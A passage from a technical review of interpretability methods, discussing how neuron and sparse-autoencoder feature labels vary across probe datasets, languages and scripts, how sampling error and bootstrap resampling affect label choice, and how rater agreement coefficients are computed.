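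| Neuron | Label on ADE20k | Score | Label on Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | "plant" | 0.082 | "potted-plant" | 0.194 |
| 386 | "autobus" | 0.067 | "bus" | 0.200 |
| 318 | "computer" | 0.079 | "tv" | 0.251 |
| 239 | "pool-table" | 0.069 | "horse" | 0.171 |
| 172 | "car" | 0.055 | "bus" | 0.101 |
| 257 | "tent" | 0.042 | "bus" | 0.279 |

The paper's main text reports that 60 of the 123 neurons have very different labels, and its appendix reports 69. Both are about half, but the count depends on judgement. For example, the appendix classes "computer" and "tv" as similar but "car" and "bus" as radically different.

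A polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both pool tables and horses, could get either label, depending on which concept is better represented in the dataset. To test this explanation, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both labels of each of the 69 neurons on both datasets. Only seven neurons reached 0.04 for both concepts. Neuron 239 scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k and 0 for "pool table" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons don't explain the result.

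A low score can also mean that the concept is rare in the dataset or has another name there, which weakens the check. With the threshold at the top 0.5% of activations, a concept that covers less than 0.02% of pixels can't reach a score of 0.04 even if the neuron is active on all of it. Pascal may have too few pool tables to show whether neuron 239 responds to them. Thirteen of the 69 neurons have the Pascal label "bus" or "airplane", and all thirteen score exactly zero for that label on ADE20k, probably because its labels for these are "autobus" and "plane".

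Names can't explain everything, though. Neuron 257 got the label "tent" on ADE20k with a score of 0.042, so "autobus" can't have scored higher there. On Pascal, "bus" scored 0.279. Either buses are much rarer in ADE20k, or the neuron responds to something about Pascal's buses that ADE20k's buses lack. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on the dataset, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

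Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence in concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell from a layer's activations whether an image shows a concept. They trained vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the similarity for "rock" was very slightly negative. In a layer of 512 neurons, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.04 above or below zero, so many of these pairs are hardly more similar than random directions.

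Yet both vectors usually detected their concept well on their own dataset, with an average AUC above 85%. When many neurons carry overlapping information, classifiers with quite different weights can give the same results, so two vectors with a low cosine similarity may still identify the same images as showing a ceiling. Testing each vector on the other dataset's images would be more informative.

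The photographs also differ. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that even a concept's position in the image matters. Its vectors for "stripes" differed measurably depending on whether the stripes in the training images were on the left or the right.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and offer a way to measure this. They retrained only the classifier's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained classifier reproduced 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests ADE20k is closer to the training data. By this standard, "pool-table" is the better-supported label for neuron 239, although its score is less than half that of "horse".

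### BERT neurons in four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that labels depended on the dataset even when people described the top inputs in their own words, so a fixed concept list can't have caused the changes. They studied BERT, an early language model, using 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence they recorded the 768 final-layer values at a special token that represents the whole sentence.

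The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets were statements about events, each starting with a date, and those from the novels described people taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

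To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

They also tried random directions, which combine the neurons with arbitrary weights, and found patterns in the top examples for 82% of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study reports no confidence intervals. With 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the difference between 80% and 82% is not meaningful. But the comparison shows that a clear pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role, since an arbitrary direction produces one about as often.

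Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. The four corpora occupy largely separate regions, which a linear classifier can tell apart with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a topic, which depends on the corpus they come from. The annotators also contributed to the patterns, because some reported them far more readily than others.

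A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. To look for both, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus, against 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora.

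If the corpora were independent, the expected rate would be the product of their separate rates, about 0.5%. The observed rate of 1.9% is nearly four times that, so some of these trends hold across corpora. But only about one in fourteen of the trends found in the novels held in all four corpora.

Later researchers have responded by mixing their sources. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes strongly activating text from both chat logs and web pages before labelling a neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes top examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. It argues that a pattern is more meaningful when it is consistent across these examples, but acknowledges that a neuron might still reach its maximum in only one kind of text.

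The BERT results suggest this could happen often. For 62% of corpus pairs, the range of a neuron's top ten activations in one corpus didn't overlap with the range in the other. If a researcher pooled such a pair, all ten top sentences would come from one corpus, and the label would describe only that corpus. Taking the top examples from each corpus separately avoids this.

### The same sentences in three languages

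Corpora differ in topic, style and vocabulary all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed a label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) kept the meaning fixed and changed only the language, script or wording. The design relies on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one script into the other without losing anything.

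Karne took 300 English sentences from news, educational and travel texts, along with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. The Serbian was in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so each sentence had four versions. A language model wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated it into the other languages. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Unrelated sentences of similar length served as a control and brought the total to 3,600 texts.

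The units were SAE features from Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. A feature counts as firing on a text if its activation at the final token is above zero. If $a_i^{(\ell)}(s)$ is that activation for feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, the set of firing features is

$$F_\ell(s) = \{\, i : a_i^{(\ell)}(s) > 0 \,\}$$

Karne first compared these sets by their Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to meaning in some form. Changing only the script of a Serbian sentence gave 0.73. If the two sets are the same size, that change replaces about one in six firing features.

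To test the labels, Karne selected pairs of a feature and a sentence in which the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The feature's label on Neuronpedia also had to describe content, such as "Olympic athletes", instead of spelling, format or a particular language. Claude Sonnet wrote the labels used in the main analysis. A label of this kind implies that the feature should fire on the same content in any form, and a failure to fire counts as a miss. For the selected pairs $P_\ell$, the miss rate for a version $c$ of the sentences is

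$$\mathrm{MR}_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|P_\ell|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P_\ell} \mathbf{1}\,[\,i \notin F_\ell(s_c)\,]$$

where $s_c$ is sentence $s$ in version $c$, and the term in the sum is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
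| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed an average of 30.1% of Serbian sentences and 7.3% of English paraphrases, a ratio of about four. At layer 16, the ratio was only 1.4. The difference between scripts also grew with depth. It was not measurable at layer 16, but at layer 53 features missed 1.35 times as many sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin script. The script difference appeared in every topic group, and labels from a second language model, Gemini Flash Lite, gave nearly the same script ratios. In the smaller Gemma models, the order of languages by miss rate was the same. In the deepest layer tested of the 1B model, the miss rate was 53.8% for Serbian and 5.9% for English, a ratio of about nine.

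The selection rule affects the comparison between languages. Every selected feature had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so the English paraphrase and Russian original are rewordings of sentences on which the feature was known to fire. Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. Compared with the Russian original, the Serbian rate at layer 53 is about twice as high instead of four times as high. But the rule also removes features that fire only in English, which an auditor who picks features by their labels would still have. The script ratio avoids both problems because the selection used neither form of Serbian.

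Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in training. English makes up 40–45% of recent web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6–7% and Serbian under 0.3%. Serbian web text is also mostly in Latin script. Miss rates rise as these shares fall. But three languages are too few to separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effects of other differences between languages, and nobody has changed the training mix to test the idea.

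### What the firing rule counts as a miss

The miss rates depend on reading each feature only at the final token. A feature for athletes might fire on "skier" in the middle of a sentence but be inactive at the end, which would be a miss under Karne's rule. Translation can change which word comes last. The two Serbian scripts have the same word order, but Gemma's tokenizer splits Serbian into about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin. If a sentence ends with a word instead of a full stop, the final token may cover a different part of that word in each script.

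Counting a feature as firing if it is active on any token could lower the miss rates for the same selected pairs but not raise them, since a feature active at the final token would still count. The ratios could move in either direction. Karne compared ways of combining tokens, but only for the overlap between feature sets, not for misses. Taking the maximum over tokens made nearly all the sets look the same, and averaging gave erratic results across layers. These results are good reasons to use the final token when comparing sets, but they don't show how much the fourfold and 1.35-fold ratios depend on that choice. Karne also found that differences in token count explain only about 3% of the variation in overlap between scripts, so tokenization is probably not the main cause of the script effect.

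The above-zero rule is strict because these SAEs set a feature's activation to zero whenever it falls below that feature's learned gate. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its gate, so a 40% fall in activation would switch off about half of the active features, although the network may still represent the concept more weakly. A miss can therefore mean a modest weakening or no response at all. Reporting the activation before the gate would distinguish the two and show whether Cyrillic produces many slightly weaker responses or a smaller number of complete failures.

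The same features missed 77% to 96% of the unrelated control sentences, so a miss rate of 35% in Cyrillic means that most of the response to the content remained.

Karne also inspected 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept, even partly, in only 58%. In the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain its labelled concept. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness", for example, fired on a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. The label is incomplete in English too in these cases, so they aren't evidence that the feature fails to recognise its concept in Serbian. Karne was the only judge and didn't inspect the English misses, so the ratio can't be corrected for such cases.

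### Measurement error or domain specificity

A label may change with the dataset because of measurement error, or because the unit does different things in different kinds of text. Both explanations have support. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the patterns an illusion, but their dataset-level concepts are real regularities within one corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features on four corpora and found low agreement even between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely cause.

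Resampling one dataset, as Yan and colleagues do, gives a baseline for how much a label varies within that dataset. If neuron 221 gets a different label from each fresh sample of Quora questions, the same sampling variation could explain its change of label on Wikipedia. If Quora samples always give "questions about songs" and Wikipedia samples always give "sentences that start with a date", the difference between the datasets is repeatable.

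Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) show in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* why comparisons between datasets also need resamples of a single dataset. On each of three question-answering datasets, they selected the few neurons that best predicted whether a model's answers were false. No neuron was selected on all three, but this is weaker evidence of domain specificity than it seems, because the selections also varied when they resampled a single dataset. The overlap between those selections was only 0.45 to 0.69 on the Jaccard index. Between datasets it was lower, from 0 to 0.29, so the dataset probably has some effect beyond resampling. However, the selections had only 4 to 10 neurons, and resamples of one dataset share many examples, which raises the overlap between their selections.

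The predictors also worked across datasets. One trained on general trivia reached an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, higher than the 0.81 it reached on trivia. Most of the selected neurons were highly correlated with others that the method had left out, so the method could select different neurons each time and still capture much the same signal. A change in the selected neurons therefore doesn't prove that the signal is specific to a dataset.

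A researcher also has to rule out the effects of names and frequencies. For the scene classifier, they could do this by merging "bus" with "autobus" and sampling both datasets so that each concept is equally common. If neuron 239 then got the same label from both datasets, the datasets would have caused the original change, not the neuron. If it still got "pool-table" from one and "horse" from the other, the photographs would be the likely cause.

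The most direct evidence that a unit is specific to a domain comes from showing it the same concept inside and outside that domain. A unit specific to legal English should respond to contracts in English but not to the same contracts in another language. Karne's script comparison is the cleanest example because the concepts, their frequencies and the wording are identical across scripts. Features miss more in Cyrillic, and random error would not favour one script so consistently. The size of the effect depends on the firing rule, but its direction is good evidence that the specificity is real.

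If a unit doesn't respond as its label predicts, the label may be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, but text about the programming language Dart, including its standard objects, activated it strongly. The feature is narrower than its label, which becomes obvious only with web development text that doesn't involve Dart.

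A feature can also fail to fire on text that closely matches text that activates it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 text snippets on which a feature was active, asked for ten similar ones, and measured how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

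People compared the failed texts with the original examples without knowing which were generated, and rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable, compared with 83% of real examples. A better label wouldn't help much with such features, because people can't see the difference between inputs that activate them and inputs that don't. The true number may be higher, since Tian and colleagues excluded most of the features they sampled, including any feature that often failed to activate on shortened versions of its own examples.

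By these tests, Karne's script effect is the strongest case for real specificity among the three main studies. The BERT patterns probably describe real regularities within each corpus, but they also appear in random directions, so they are weak evidence of what any one neuron does in general. The scene classifier case will stay unsettled until someone equalises the names and frequencies.

The label's purpose determines whether a real difference between datasets counts as error, and whether a reliability study should treat dataset as a fixed or a random facet. A researcher who wants to describe the "Olympic athletes" feature can make the label more accurate by adding that the feature is less reliable in Serbian Cyrillic. An auditor who uses a "deception" feature to monitor Serbian text needs it to fire on deceptive text in Serbian, so a miss is an error even if the feature is perfectly consistent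 in English.

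## Sampling error within one dataset

A unit can get different labels even from two samples of the same source. If the two best candidate labels have nearly equal true scores, which one scores higher in a sample depends on chance.

Suppose a unit's true IoU, the score that unlimited inputs from the same source would give, is 0.40 with "dog" and 0.38 with "pet". If, for each concept, 500 inputs in the sample activate the unit, show the concept or do both, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.022. If the errors are independent, "pet" scores higher than "dog" in about 26% of samples.

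The errors for "dog" and "pet" are correlated because the researcher scores both labels on the same inputs, and the labels agree on most of them. Their order is therefore more stable than the calculation suggests. A long list of candidates makes the order less stable. If ten labels all have a true IoU of 0.38 and independent errors, each scores highest a tenth of the time, and the highest score averages about 0.41. Picking the highest-scoring label therefore inflates its score, which is another reason to score a label on fresh inputs.

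### An error bound for a list of candidates

Yan and colleagues compare labelling a unit to training a network. Training searches a set of possible networks for one that matches human labels, while labelling searches a set of concepts for one that matches a unit. Both maximise a score on a sample, so the theory of how far training scores can mislead also applies to labels.

Write $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ for the true score of concept $c$ on unit $f$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ for the estimate. For one candidate, let $r(\delta)$ be a margin that the error reaches with probability at most $\delta$:

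$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)| \ge r(\delta)\big) \le \delta$$

A researcher with $|C|$ candidates needs all the estimates to be close at once. If each one fails with probability at most $\delta/|C|$, the probability that any fails is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{c \in C} |\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)| \le r(\delta/|C|)$$

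The result requires a finite list and inputs drawn independently from one population. On their project page, Yan and colleagues add that the score must be between 0 and 1.

The winner's true score can then fall short of the best candidate's by at most $2r$, since the winner's estimate may be $r$ too high and the best candidate's $r$ too low. This bound limits the loss in score but doesn't guarantee the right label. "Dog" and "pet" differ by only 0.02, so either could satisfy the bound.

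For the common scoring rules, the margin has the same form,

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the effective number of inputs. The rules differ in which inputs count. The table takes 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, so $\delta/|C| = 0.00005$ and the logarithm is 10.6. The unit is active on 500 inputs, and the concept occurs in only 10 of those and nowhere else.

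| Scoring rule | Inputs that count | $m$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| IoU | Those that activate the unit or show the concept | 500 | 0.10 |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | Those that activate the unit | 500 | 0.10 |
| Share of concept inputs that activate the unit | Those that show the concept | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUC | $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $\rho$ is the concept's frequency | 10 | 0.73 |

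Yan and colleagues call the third rule precision and the fourth recall, which reverses the usage in the "pets" example. They also define the cells for IoU, precision and recall as shares of the dataset in their summary of the rates, but the formula needs counts, which they use in their appendix.

An error of 0.10 is large compared with Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04. A stricter activation threshold makes the error larger. If the unit is active on 0.5% of inputs instead of 5%, the IoU bound for this concept rises to 0.33. Adding candidates has a much smaller effect, because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 candidates raises the accuracy bound only from 0.023 to 0.026.

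The small bound for accuracy is less useful than it looks, because a label that never applies scores 0.95 for a unit active on 5% of inputs. The bound of 0.73 for AUC is almost uninformative. AUC also fails the extra-labels test that Oikarinen and colleagues designed.

Researchers who score pixels or tokens can't use the raw count as $m$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to show the same object, so 10,000 photographs carry far less information than millions of independent pixels would.

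### Worst-case bounds and typical errors

The bounds hold for any unit and any concept, so the usual error should be smaller. To compare the rules in practice, Yan and colleagues simulated a unit that is active on 5% of inputs and two concepts, one common and one rare. The common concept occurs in 5% of inputs, and the unit is active on 60% of those. The rare concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, and the unit is active on 90% of those. They drew 1,000 datasets at each size and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed within.

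Accuracy converged fastest for both concepts. AUC came next for the common concept, ahead of IoU, precision and recall. For the rare concept, AUC and recall converged much more slowly than IoU and precision, as expected from the effective sample sizes.

The next table compares the worst-case bound for a single candidate with the typical error for these two concepts at 10,000 inputs. The typical errors come from the standard formula for the sampling error of a proportion.

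| Scoring rule | Concept | Worst-case bound | Typical 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Common | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| AUC | Common | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| IoU | Common | 0.051 | 0.037 |
| IoU | Rare | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| AUC | Rare | 0.43 | About 0.1 |

The bounds use Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable case, a proportion near one half. The common concept has a true IoU of 0.43, so its bound is 1.4 times the typical error. The rare concept has a true IoU of 0.018, and its bound is about five times the typical error. That typical error, 0.012, is still two thirds of the rare concept's true IoU, so sampling error can easily reorder rare concepts.

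A second simulation used 1,000 candidates with frequencies from 0.01% to 10% and measured how far the winner's true score fell below the best candidate's. This loss shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs. The simulated concepts had no built-in relations, but a real list includes related pairs such as "dog" and "pet". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores such relations and could be tighter for a particular list.

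Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. CLIP-Dissect needs no annotators because it gets its concept scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. One neuron's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". The researchers judged that the labels became more accurate with more images, but they give only a few examples.

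### Label sets from resampling

A researcher usually has one dataset and can't keep collecting new ones. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing $n$ inputs from the existing $n$ with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and about 37% are missing. Yan and colleagues use it to replace a single label with a set:

1. Draw $K$ resamples, each as large as the original dataset.
2. Run the labelling method unchanged on each resample and record the winner.
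3. Sort the labels by number of wins, and add them to the set in that order until they account for at least $t$ of the $K$ wins.

With $K = 100$ and $t = 95$, a unit whose labels won 60, 25, 8, 4 and 3 times gets a set of four labels. The procedure takes little compute when the researcher can reuse the activations. For CLIP-Dissect on a ConvNeXt network, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with 1,198 candidates, but with 20,000 candidates the resamples took longer than computing the activations.

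Yan and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 with 100 resamples. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but they sometimes included a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses where in the image the activation occurs.

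Their results on two other networks make that explanation doubtful:

| Network | Wins for the top label, Network Dissection | Wins for the top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed for 90% of wins, Network Dissection | Labels needed for 90% of wins, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

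On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection still uses location, but its top label ranks first in only 28% of resamples, and CLIP-Dissect is more stable. A method's stability on one network may not carry over to another.

The counts also depend on the wording of the candidate labels. If a list has both "bus" and "autobus" and annotators use them interchangeably, the two labels split the wins, and a unit that responds consistently to buses looks unstable. Merging synonyms before counting would fix this.

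### Does the set contain the best label?

Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains $c^*$, the candidate with the highest true score. They assume that $c^*$ is on the list and beats every other candidate by a gap of at least $\Delta$. If every estimate is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, $c^*$ must win. The probability $p$ that one trial picks another label is then at most the solution of

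$$r(p/|C|) = \Delta/2$$

With 500 effective inputs and 1,000 candidates, the IoU gap must be at least 0.21 to reach $p = 0.05$. Few units could meet this condition. The six example neurons in the scene classifier that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested had winning scores between 0.04 and 0.28. Guaranteeing the same $p$ for a gap of 0.02, like the one between "dog" and "pet", would take about 53,000 effective inputs, or roughly a million images if 5% of them count.

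The theorem also assumes that the resamples are independent, but they all come from one dataset. If "pet" leads in that dataset by luck, it leads in most of the resamples too. In the opening example, "pet" wins 26% of fresh samples, so it has practically no chance of winning at least 95 of 100 independent samples. But it typically wins at least 95 of 100 resamples if it leads by at least 1.64 standard errors in the original dataset, which happens about 1% of the time. The set then leaves out "dog", the correct answer. A 1% risk of this error is tolerable, but the theorem's reasoning would put the risk at practically zero.

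There is a further problem with the formula. Let $k$ be the number of resamples whose winner is in the set. The theorem gives the lower limit as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

while the proof ends with

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} (1-p)^i p^{K-i}$$

The two formulas swap $p$ and $1-p$. For $K = 100$, $k = 95$ and $p = 0.05$, the first gives 0.44 and the second gives practically zero. The second is the probability of at most four successes in 100 trials, so it gets smaller as the trials get more reliable. The mistake occurs one step earlier, where the proof needs the probability of at least a certain number of successes but sums the probabilities of at most that number.

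The argument itself is easy to repair. If $c^*$ is missing from the set, then all $k$ resamples with a winner in the set picked something else, so there were at least $k$ failures. With independent trials, the limit should be

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

which is almost exactly 1 in this example. The theorem's own formula is therefore too pessimistic here, but correcting it doesn't help with the dependence between resamples.

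Statisticians had the same difficulty ranking schools and genes. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that the ordinary bootstrap gets the distribution of ranks wrong when items are tied or nearly tied. In their example, five items are equally good, but chance has raised one item's estimate by one standard error. That item's average rank is 1.95 across resamples but would be 3 across fresh samples. The resampled ranks also vary too little, so the bootstrap understates the uncertainty in the ranking.

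Hall and Miller recommend smaller resamples, which are more sensitive to near-ties. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, resamples with 35.5% of the data gave intervals 58% longer on average. A researcher could do the same with labels, but small resamples may contain very few examples of a rare concept. Hall and Miller also find that the ordinary bootstrap often identifies which ranks are possible even when it gets their probabilities wrong. Their result for tied items assumes separate data for each item, so it doesn't apply exactly to labels scored on shared inputs. Still, it's a reason to trust the list of labels that win a fair number of resamples more than the exact percentages they win.

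Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, build a confidence set for the best of many options without needing a clear gap between the top scores. They split the data in half. For each candidate, they use one half to find its strongest rival and the other to test whether that rival is really better. The set keeps every candidate whose rival is not shown to be better. In large samples, the set's coverage guarantee holds with ties, any number of candidates and strongly related scores, as "dog" and "pet" would have.

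The method compares averages, so it works directly for accuracy. IoU is a ratio of totals, so the test would have to be adapted for it. Splitting the data also reduces precision, and the method will return large sets of labels when candidates nearly tie. A large set is the right result when the data can't separate the candidates, and for labels this method looks like a better basis than the coverage theorem.

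### The limits of one dataset

Yan and colleagues describe stability as getting the same concept from different probe datasets, but their experiments resample one dataset at a time. Each resample contains only images from the original dataset, so the scene classifier's neuron 239 could get the label "pool-table" in all 100 resamples of ADE20k and "horse" in all 100 resamples of Pascal.

Resampling also makes scores look more precise than they are if the inputs come in groups. Sentences from one novel share characters and vocabulary, but resampling individual sentences treats them as independent. Researchers should resample whole novels, or whole photographs when the method scores pixels. Van der Ben and colleagues found that SAE scores also vary between draws, so sampling error affects free descriptions as well as labels chosen from a list.

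### How many examples a labeller needs

A labeller writing free descriptions may have a dataset of millions of tokens but sees only a handful of examples. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares three methods, which give the labelling model the top 5, 10 and 20 examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that earlier work suggests little improvement beyond the top 5 to 10 examples, and describes a method that picks 15 at random from the 1,000 strongest.

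A small sample of examples can easily miss a second concept. Suppose a tenth of a unit's strong activations come from a concept unrelated to the rest. Five randomly chosen strong examples include at least one of these with probability 41%, ten with 65%, twenty with 88% and fifty with over 99%. The very strongest examples aren't a random sample, so a second concept that produces slightly weaker activations could take more examples to find.

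But average label quality improves only slowly with more examples. *FADE* (2025) tested 5, 15 and 50 examples on 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from a Gemma model. Its clarity score measures whether text written to fit the label activates the neuron or feature more than other text does. Clarity rose from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons and from 0.56 to 0.60 for SAE features. Two other scores, which measure how well the concept matches strong activations in ordinary text, rose by 0.02 to 0.05.

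*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that the median detection score levelled off as the number of examples increased. This score is the share of a scorer's predictions that are correct, as in SAEBench, and random labels get 0.51. The median was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. The middle half of features ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85, so scores varied much more between features than with the number of examples.

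The choice of examples had a similar effect to their number. Selecting from the whole range of activations instead of the top raised the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74, and the median on a related test of whether the right tokens are marked as active from 0.73 to 0.77. A third score, based on the similarity between the label and the text, fell slightly. Labels from top examples were more specific but fitted weak activations less well. Scoring those labels on top examples alone would hide this problem because such a test measures only recall, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out.

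These studies compare average scores and don't check whether a unit keeps its label. To check this, a researcher would need to give the labeller several separate sets of examples for each unit and compare the descriptions.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested how the number of examples affects the simpler judgement of whether a neuron responds to one visual feature or several. They showed GPT-5.4 a neuron's top 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images, with maps of where the neuron was active. The share of neurons judged to have a single feature fell as the number of images grew, and began to settle at around 20 images. This is consistent with small sets often missing a neuron's second concept.

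They did this for neurons with a close match in an independently trained model and for neurons without one. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same however many images they used. A researcher who only wants to compare two groups may therefore need fewer examples than one who wants to estimate what share of neurons have a single meaning.

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's top 20 images were enough to predict its behaviour on new ones. They showed GPT-5.4 those 20 and asked it to pick the next five strongest from a set of ten, with the other five taken from the weaker half of the dataset. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test was easy because it left out images of middling strength, yet GPT-5.4 still missed 30% of the images ranked just below the top 20.

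## Human raters and agreement statistics

To score a label such as "dog", a researcher has to know which inputs show a dog, and often asks people to judge. Two people sometimes give different answers for the same input, so the score depends on who did the rating. Agreement statistics measure how often raters differ, but not whether they are right, because raters can agree on a wrong answer.

### Correcting agreement for chance

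The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of inputs that two raters put in the same category. With $m$ raters, it is the average over all pairs of raters. If $n_{ij}$ of them put input $i$ in category $j$, their agreement on that input is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

and percent agreement, $p_o$, is the average of $P_i$ over the inputs. If two of three raters see a dog, one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_i = 1/3$.

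Raters who answer at random also agree some of the time. Most coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Jacob Cohen published the best-known one, kappa, in 1960. Joseph Fleiss introduced a version for more than two raters in 1971. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. In the table, $p_{1j}$ and $p_{2j}$ are the shares of inputs that the first and second rater put in category $j$, and $\bar p_j$ is the share for all raters together. $K$ is the number of categories, $N$ the number of ratings, and $N_j$ the number of ratings in category $j$.

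| Coefficient | Ratings it suits | $p_e$ | What counts as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | $\sum_j p_{1j}\,p_{2j}$ | Each rater answers at random, at that rater's own rates |
| Fleiss's kappa | A fixed number of raters per input, unordered categories | $\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,2}$ | All raters answer at random, at the same pooled rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps; categories, ranks or numbers | $\sum_j \frac{N_j(N_j-1)}{N(N-1)}$ for unordered categories | A random shuffle of the ratings among the inputs |
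| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered categories | $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_j \bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$ | Raters guess only on hard inputs, which are few if one answer dominates |

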